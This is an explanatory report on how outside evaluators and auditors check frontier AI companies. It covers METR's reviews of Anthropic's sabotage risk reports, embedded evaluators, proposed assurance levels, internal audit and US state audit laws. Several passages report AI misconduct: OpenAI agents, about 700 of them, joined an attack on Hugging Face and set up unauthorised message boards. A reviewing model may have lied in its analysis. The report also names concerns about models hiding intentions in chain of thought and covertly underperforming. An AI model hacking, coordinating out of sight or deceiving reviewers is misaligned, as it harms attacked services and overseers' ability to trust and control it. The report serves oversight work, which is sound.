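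METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, it relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public institutions, including the UK AI Security Institute. But it accepts free access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. This access can be worth a lot of money. In one investigation, METR used about $400,000 of OpenAI's computing credits.

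It is unclear who would pay for much more of this work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a viable business model.

### Practice at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues compared outside assessments on seven dimensions: reporting, access, rigour, standardisation, continuous monitoring, scope, and scale and independence. Most assessors had little more access than a paying customer, who can send a model questions and read its answers. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and sometimes had only days. Each assessment had its own confidential contract, which regulators seldom saw. Public reports often left out the method, and some did not name the assessor.

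Companies also often changed a model after an assessment without inviting the assessors back, so the results might not apply to the new version. Some companies changed the model during the tests. A provider short of computing power might switch to a weaker version without telling anyone, and the assessor might have no way to notice.

The government institutes, METR and Apollo had more access than other assessors, but it was still limited. Brundage and colleagues knew of assessors who had tested models through the usual customer interface, and of assessors being given some internal documents, models' written reasoning, versions without safety training, private assurances from companies, and one staff interview. They knew of no established precedent for assessing a company's risk culture or internal processes. Several of them work at METR or Apollo, so they know these private arrangements well,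 but they also have an interest in getting more access.

### The closest looks at a company

METR has carried out most of the assessments that came closest to examining a company itself. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and a second review (2026) assess Anthropic's written arguments that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The newest arrangement places METR staff inside Anthropic (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

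| Assessment | Duration | Records and staff seen | Company's control over publication | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Full report, an internal review, test samples; calls with staff and one private interview | Review for confidential information | Revised the report; METR's significant objections fell from six to three |
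| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Full report; answers on more than two dozen points | Redactions and a general veto | Revised the report; METR dropped two significant objections |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Six days on site, 29 July to 16 August 2026 | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the agents' message board; nine researchers | Redaction of any non-public information | Supplied more data; METR did not assess its repairs |
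| Embedded team at Anthropic | Announced 15 October 2026, no end date reported | Most internal systems; not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Narrow redactions, no veto | None reported at the announcement |

OpenAI also invited outsiders to review its safety work on gpt-oss, a model it released in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve, and the reviewers assessed whether OpenAI had tried hard enough. According to the model's system card, they saw a draft paper and unpublished details of the method, and had a one-hour question session with the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, and summarised in the card the changes it made and three urgent recommendations it did not adopt. The review did not cover how OpenAI's managers decided to release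 the model.

### What the reviews of Anthropic changed

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's first report of this kind, partly as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

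METR first gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to covertly underperform on skills the company's safety policy tracks. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. One interview is very little evidence, but the method is sound because managers who gave false answers would risk being contradicted by their own staff.

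METR's questions led to at least one important correction. AI models often reason in writing before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to hide its intentions. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

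In its second review, METR also questioned a staff survey that Anthropic had used to reach a judgement. Anthropic had written in its sabotage report that none of the 16 staff surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to the model's system card, five had first said that this was likely or already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. They may instead have misunderstood the question, but a reader of the sabotage report alone would not have known that any answers had changed.

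In the first review, METR also asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage. This question was about the company rather than the model, and METR did not report checking the answer independently.

### Timing

Both reviews began after Anthropic had released the models, so METR could correct the company's reasoning but not influence the decision to release. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. That track record is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it would not have been available on the day of the release.

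OpenAI initially gave its investigators, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, two days on site. It invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they got a much larger set, and they significantly expanded and revised their report.

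Because they also had little time to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in some of its analysis. With several months, people could have checked far more of the transcripts themselves, though probably not all.

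### Scope

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered topics such as which models were involved, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the attack, and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

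Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR's report says the period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the weeks in May and June when OpenAI's agents were posting on the German wiki.

METR writes in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers said the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. It published this on 26 August, nine days before Reuters revealed the wiki posts. The investigators had therefore heard that the problem was older and wider than the Hugging Face attack, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover it. Asking about earlier incidents might have revealed the wiki posts sooner.

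The investigators also could not test the model mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could check how the model behaved under different instructions.

OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis of the attack. METR praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly and providing more data when asked. The agreement kept the investigation narrow, but OpenAI seems to have cooperated well within those limits.

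In other exercises, outside assessors have examined more of how companies operate. METR says one of its employees spent three weeks in March 2026 testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. In October METR reported that outsiders with extensive access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI extended its coverage.

### Publication

METR has gained more freedom to publish, but unevenly. Anthropic made no changes to METR's first review. For the second, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. It did not use the veto, though METR reworded one point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

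METR then negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could approve which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public one, but had no other editorial control.

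In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the agreement. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR states whether it thinks a company has removed anything important without an explanation, and in this case it said that OpenAI had not. Without that statement, readers would have to take the company's word that the missing material did not matter.

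But METR does not always judge what a company leaves out. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence for its section on automated research. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

An assessor may also soften a report without any redaction. METR admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, and it published plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* therefore went too far in arguing that OpenAI had so much control that nobody should call the report independent "in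 any sense". But the commenter is right that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident.

### The fight over embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic and said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

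Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. But Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Though hard to object to in principle, such a clause can give a company wide control over what evaluators publish if the company also decides what counts as confidential.

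The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole one of its access keys for public models after a researcher accidentally exposed an internal tool to the internet. The attacker could also have seen some sensitive model outputs, though METR believes this did not happen. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes the six levels of confidentiality METR uses to limit such risks.

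The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are better for METR than its terms in March. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. The evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, so that even METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

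Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners, while Anthropic chose METR. METR can't see model architecture because it also works with Anthropic's competitors, although Anthropic says it may share such details when the stakes justify it.

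Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Most will be below the top tier, which included only METR at the announcement. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, so Accenture has a large commercial interest in the relationship.

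Embedded evaluators can inform the public but can't stop a release. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company commits to having embedded evaluators but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. METR could therefore publish a warning about a model, and Anthropic could still release it.

OpenAI had not presented a plan for embedded evaluators by mid-October, but in November it agreed to give four outside groups access to internal resources. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what the company called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not show who is right.

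Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, evaluators at OpenAI could get every file they request and still miss what employees know but have not written down. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let assessors interview staff in private.

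## How would an audit of a whole company work?

In an audit of a whole company, outsiders would check its safety claims against its internal records and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good practice. Assessors already do parts of this work at a few companies, on terms the companies largely set. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard process for all of it. Their lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who launched a nonprofit called AVERI alongside the proposal, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says the institute isn't trying to become the auditor, though it plans some pilot audits.

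### From scope to expiry

Auditors would start by settling which dangers to examine. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse of a model, such as for a cyberattack
- behaviour that nobody intended, such as an AI system deleting critical files
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harm that grows out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm

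They compared this list with the 300 newest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. The list covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. The last item goes beyond California's SB 53 and would let an audit cover the states' complaints about ChatGPT and teenagers. The list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

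For each risk, auditors would verify the company's claims and then judge its practices against both its own policies and outside standards. If they used only the company's own policies, a company could pass by promising almost nothing. But the outside standards lack detail, because most laws on frontier AI require a safety policy without saying much about what it must contain. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) relays a report that the three companies plan a joint body to set benchmarks for their public safety commitments. California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

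The auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. They would check the hardware because a gap in the records of how the company used its chips may point to a large undisclosed training run. They would examine governance to decide how far to trust everything else, since a risk assessment deserves less weight if its author's bonus depended on the launch date.

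Auditors would need access to people as well as files. Brundage and colleagues list board minutes, approval emails, incident reports and decision logs as sources, along with formal interviews, casual conversations and attendance at meetings. Auditors could read the most sensitive material in a "clean room", an isolated environment that limits what can leave it, and a company could divide its secrets among several auditors. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

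To test a claim about a model, auditors could rerun some of the company's own tests, add private ones, and check that they are testing the version customers use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and pass marks before seeing any results. The company would promise not to look at the private test questions or train on them. Auditors could also plant distinctive data among the questions to help detect later whether a model had learned from them.

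Auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the inquiry if they found something unexpected. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not have this freedom, because they had agreed on their questions with OpenAI in advance.

The company would then see the draft findings. It could correct factual errors, supply evidence that the auditors had missed and answer their provisional conclusions. The auditors would record these responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final audit record, so that readers could judge how the auditors had dealt with each objection. The company could not veto the findings, but an arbitrator could settle any remaining disputes.

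The board and senior executives would get the full report, and in some cases so would regulators. Giving it to the board matters most, because directors would no longer depend on the chief executive to tell them about the risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that other employees could see a lightly redacted version. Some of them might notice if managers had misled the auditors. The company could publish a summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditors that the summary is fair.

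An audit's conclusions would hold only while certain conditions, such as the model version and its safety settings, stayed the same. If one of these changed materially, the auditors would flag or downgrade their conclusion until they had reviewed it. They might examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor settings that can change daily. Deciding which changes count as material is the hard part. Developers adjust their systems constantly, so a strict rule could cancel a certificate within days, while a loose one could keep it valid after the safeguards it described were gone.

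### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state which of the four AI Assurance Levels applies:

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's word | Scope | Error and deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents; a few key staff | Heavy | One system and the decisions about it | Can expose glaring errors; cannot rule out deception |
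| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Moderate; auditors rely mainly on direct evidence but assume their samples are representative | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Can rule out many errors in the areas examined; cannot rule out a sustained cover-up |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; any relevant record, decision or employee; continuous monitoring | Low; auditors assume that their monitoring tools work | The whole company | Can rule out most errors and most concealment, but not very sophisticated deception |
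| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Almost none | The whole company, including attempts to evade the audit | Can rule out significant deception, apart from wholly new techniques |

The level describes the auditors' confidence, not the company's merit. An auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

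Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it. An audit at this level takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, by their very uncertain estimate. Auditors can notice that a company's documents contradict its policy, or that a model gives dangerous help under standard tests. They learn little about the rest of the company, and their conclusions go out of date quickly.

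Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 audits of the most advanced companies soon. These companies are likely to create the most dangerous systems first, so a mistaken audit would do the public more harm. An AAL-2 audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. It could reveal that a company had published only its favourable test results, or that staff routinely skipped a step in the written release process. Brundage and colleagues thought such audits could be practical by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. But even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, which a reader who sees the word "audited" could easily miss.

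The two highest levels are not yet feasible, partly because auditors would have to know that nothing important was missing. An employee could carry a stolen model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or turn off a safety feature with a small change to the software. Tracking all of a company's computing power would limit how large a hidden project could be, but nobody can yet do this well enough for the highest levels.

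Secrecy is another obstacle, because the evidence that would convince a sceptic is often what a company most needs to protect. Arms inspectors have the same difficulty. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about private data without revealing the data, could help, but they currently take too much computing power to use at scale. The privacy group OpenMined has tested another approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure hardware so that the developer and the tester could each keep their material private. So far they have tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

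Auditors would also have to keep watching, since a company can change a system in seconds. Brundage and colleagues point to embedded inspectors, whom US regulators already use at large banks and nuclear plants. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended that developers start hosting embedded assessors immediately. The assessors would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate concerns. METR's team inside Anthropic has some of the access that AAL-3 would require, but it cannot see the design of Anthropic's models.

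Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They estimated that either would cost several million dollars a year, which is trivial for a company that has just raised more than $100 billion. The main obstacles are therefore the shortage of technical methods and qualified people, and the need for the company's consent.

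### Where internal audit fits

Outside auditors will never see as much of a company's daily work as its staff do. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers should borrow the three-lines model, which many listed companies use to divide responsibility for risk. Managers and their teams build the products and are responsible for the risks. Risk and compliance staff advise and challenge the managers. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board.

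Suppose the managers responsible for a new model think it is ready to release, but a risk specialist objects that nobody tested whether it could help with cyberattacks. The internal auditors would find out how the company chose its tests, whether the objection reached the right people and whether anyone answered it. They would not decide whether to release the model. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate.

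This would especially help non-executive directors, because most of them work part-time. Internal auditors could also attend meetings to see whether staff apply the safety framework seriously or merely as a formality. Schuett suggests they could receive reports from whistleblowers too. An engineer could then take a sensitive warning to someone independent of management without sending it outside the company.

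Schuett admits that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, even when the auditors formally report to the board. Checks could delay a release by weeks or months, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. The three-lines structure itself therefore needs checking. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) expects a board's audit committee to examine whether the structure works in practice, with an external auditor's help if necessary.

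When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit team of this kind, though he could judge only from public information. Progress was modest by the end of 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were paying for outside tests of particular models and for security certificates, but found little evidence of similar checks on company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Microsoft was a partial exception because it had a company-wide internal audit.

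The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, may encourage more of them to create internal audit teams. Signatories must make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. But the code lets each company choose the assessor, so a signatory could comply without creating an internal audit team.

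Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive evidence could then stay with employees, while the specialists would supply skills and some independence. A company could also start with an outside firm and build its own team later. The British bank Monzo did this, moving from a fully outsourced service in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024. AI developers would have to be careful about recruiting auditors from their own safety teams, because an engineer who helped to design a safeguard should not then audit it.

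External auditors could save time by using an internal team's work, but they would have to recheck some of it. If managers had influenced the internal team, an outside firm that accepted the team's findings unchecked would repeat any resulting errors and make them seem more credible.

### Testing one claim about a committee

Suppose a developer announces that "an independent committee reviewed the risks before release". Brundage and colleagues describe the levels and the kinds of record that auditors could use, but they do not apply them to this example.

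| Level | Minutes | Messages | Interviews | Decision records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The meeting about this model | A few, chosen by the company | The chair and one or two key staff | The committee's terms of reference and the signed approval |
| AAL-2 | This release and a sample of others, unredacted | Approval emails and disputes about those releases | Committee members, objectors and staff from several departments, chosen by the auditors | The papers the committee received, and the test results behind them |
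| AAL-3 | All meetings, some of which auditors attend | Continuing access to messages about safety | Anyone relevant | Each major decision as the company makes it |
| AAL-4 | All meetings, with tamper-evident dates | All relevant messages, in tamper-evident logs | Short-notice interviews by separate audit teams | Approvals that auditors can match to the exact model running on the company's hardware |

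At AAL-1, auditors could confirm that the company has minutes dated before the release and that the committee's members don't report to the head of product. A dishonest company could fool them by backdating the minutes. An honest company could also mislead them if the committee had spent only ten minutes on a summary that left out the worst results. "Before release" might be literally true even if employees had already used the model for months. The auditors could safely say that they saw a record of a meeting, but not that the committee reviewed the risks carefully.

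AAL-2 auditors could compare the committee's papers with the original test results. If the tests revealed a serious fault that was missing from the papers, the committee reviewed only the risks that managers chose to show it. Gomez and colleagues also suggest looking for releases that went ahead despite a recorded, unresolved safety concern, and for cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or changed a decision. A committee that has never changed anything may have seen only good proposals, but auditors should ask its members what they would have refused.

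Sampling can miss problems, though. If managers bypassed the committee in two of their last 20 releases, auditors who chose five of the 20 at random would have a 55% chance of missing both. Managers could also settle disputes by phone, so that the emails contained only the agreed result, or coach employees before their interviews.

Good documents can also hide failures in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known weaknesses that the attackers exploited. Similarly, a committee might approve a model on condition that engineers add a safeguard, without anyone checking that they did. Auditors would have to test the safeguard as well as read the approval.

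At AAL-3, auditors could attend the meeting and follow the decision as it happened. They would notice if the chair cut off a difficult question or if managers released the model before the committee had replied. But they could miss an agreement the chief executive reached with members over dinner the night before, and members might ask harder questions because auditors were present. A company could also appoint members who were formally independent but already known to agree with its plans.

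AAL-4 auditors could establish when the minutes were written and whether the company released the model that the committee approved. Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks would make forgery much harder. They would be far less useful for judging independence, because logs don't record why a member voted yes. For that, auditors would depend on separate interviews and on people willing to report a private deal. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers for some disclosures, such as reports of hidden computing power. AAL-4 would therefore probably support a claim about a committee less strongly than a claim that a company has no secret training runs.

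### How could auditors check a company's communications?

The same auditors could check factual safety claims in a company's publicity. Brundage and colleagues include press releases, social media posts and interviews among their sources, and suggest comparing public documents with private ones to see whether a company has withheld something. Gomez and colleagues count the integrity of a company's external disclosures as part of its governance. These checks would work for a statement that a model refused 94% of harmful requests, but would reveal less about a reassuring tone, a selective account or a campaign whose sponsor is hidden.

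Neither paper sets out a separate audit of communications. As an illustration, such an audit could examine a register of claims, the evidence for each claim, a record of corrections and a list of payments to outside speakers.

The company would use the register to record every checkable statement it made about safety, with the exact words, the date, the speaker, the audience and the person who approved it. Each entry would also identify the model version and the evidence the company had that day. Auditors would search speeches, advertisements and testimony to lawmakers for claims the company had left out. They could then check a random sample of claims, plus every safety claim made to investors or lawmakers.

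Auditors could estimate how common unsupported claims are by checking a random sample. If a company made 400 claims in a year and auditors found six unsupported ones in a sample of 60, the rate for the whole year would probably lie between about 5% and 20%. Critics who collect a company's worst statements can't calculate this rate, even if every example is accurate.

Evidence for a company's public statement should date from before the statement. Suppose an executive says without evidence that a model is safe for teenagers, and tests a month later support the claim. Auditors should still count it as unsupported when made, because the executive was guessing and the next guess may be wrong.

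To detect omissions, auditors would have to start from the internal records, not the published text. They could go through the full list of test results and incidents and ask which ones would have changed a reasonable reader's view. They might find, for example, something like the changed survey answers that Anthropic left out of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Tone is harder to judge, but auditors could test its effect on readers. They might show a company's announcement to one group and a plain summary of the same facts to another, then ask both groups how likely a serious failure is. If the first group thought the risk was much lower, the wording probably reassured people more than the facts did. This would not show that anyone meant to mislead. Auditors could learn more about intent from earlier drafts, especially if someone had removed a warning that the safety team wanted to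 keep.

The record of corrections would include when an employee first noticed each error, when the company corrected it and where the correction appeared. Auditors could ask whether the correction went to roughly the same audience as the original claim. For example, a footnote in a revised system card would not reach many of the people who heard the claim in a television interview. A long list of corrections should not automatically count against a company, since a careless company might have a short list because nobody looked for errors.

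To find hidden sponsorship, auditors would need the company's financial records. The company would list its payments to advocacy groups, consultants, academics, influencers and anyone else who speaks in public about its products or the laws that affect it. Auditors would compare the list with contracts and bank records, then read a sample of what the recipients published to see whether they had disclosed the money. Such an audit could have found that OpenAI funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition and that emails to charities did not make this clear.

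This check would miss payments that never pass through the company's accounts. For example, Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future came from him and his wife, not from OpenAI. Auditors could ask senior executives to declare such gifts, but would have to rely on honest answers or public filings. An agency could also hire another firm, which might pay influencers without telling the original client. Contracts could require every firm in the chain to report who it paid, though auditors might still need access to those firms' accounts.

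An audit like this could also lead companies to make vaguer statements, since nobody can check "we take safety seriously" against a test log. Auditors could discourage this by reporting how many of a company's safety statements were too vague to verify. They should not grade the company's political opinions. A company is free to argue against a safety law, and the auditor would check the facts it cites and whether its audience could tell who was paying for the argument.

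## What outside audits do laws and voluntary agreements now require?

Illinois's SB 315 is the only US law that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and the requirement starts in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish safety information but not to have it independently checked. The earliest audits may come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord of September 2026. Six companies have promised under it to hire an auditor by the end of December.

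| Regime | Who is covered | What is audited | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees the report | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law's main duties, including the company's own framework | The company | The company in full; the state and the public with redactions | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
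| California, SB 53 | Same thresholds | No audit required | – | – | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation of its other duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar thresholds | No audit required | – | – | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million, for its other duties |
| California, SB 813 | Auditors that want state approval | Controls needed to comply with state law, if a company volunteers | The company | No duty to publish | State rules due by 1 January 2028 | None for companies; an auditor can lose its approval |
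| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable models | The model, by outsiders; risk management, by an assessor inside or outside the company | The company | EU AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX (for xAI) | The company's own controls | The company | A committee of the company's board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | None |

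### SB 315 in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its computing threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model, including later fine-tuning. By a rough calculation, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take three months to perform that many. The revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could therefore train a very large model without being required to have an audit.

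From 2028, each covered developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include its danger thresholds, its safeguards, how it reviews them before a release, and the risks of using a model internally. The developer must also retain an independent auditor every year.

Lawyers disagree about what the auditor has to examine. DLA Piper (2026) describes audits of AI models, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits of model risks and mitigations, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes a check on whether a company follows its framework. The bill the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an audit of compliance with all of Section 10. That section covers the framework, but it also requires companies to publish a report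 with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. An auditor might test a model to check compliance with one of these requirements, but the law does not require such a test.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out its safety policies. An auditor could report, for example, that the official in charge of the framework learned of a release only after product managers had approved it. No other US law gives outsiders such direct access to an AI company's internal governance.

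The law does not specify how thorough the audit must be. Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, though the company may require them to read on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The audit provisions do not mention interviews, which METR used to check Anthropic's answers. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

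There is also no deadline for finishing. A developer that hires its auditor late in 2028 might not publish the results until 2029.

### Who can read the Illinois audit

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, but only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law gives the auditor no explicit right to object publicly to a redaction, whereas METR can do so at Anthropic.

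The state may not see much more than the public does. The company sends a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the right of those two offices to request the report is also "subject to the redactions". Another section exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports. If it can't, nobody outside the company and its auditor will be able to judge whether the redactions were fair.

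The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework. A critical report carries no penalty by itself, but the deviations it describes might. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost. A company that skipped its first audit might therefore lose little money, and the damage to its reputation would probably deter it more than the fine.

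A separate duty to disclose ownership starts on 1 January 2027. Private developers must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, while publicly traded developers must name only those who own at least 50%. These disclosures could add something to what is known about OpenAI but little to what is known about Anthropic, whose founders control half the votes without owning half the company.

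### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by disclosing that.

New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026, requires similar disclosures. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Crowell & Moring both find that neither New York nor California requires an audit like Illinois's. Some accounts say the RAISE Act does require an annual audit, possibly because an early version of the bill did.

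California has since begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry for them and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The same day he signed SB 813, under which the state will approve independent verification organisations (IVOs).

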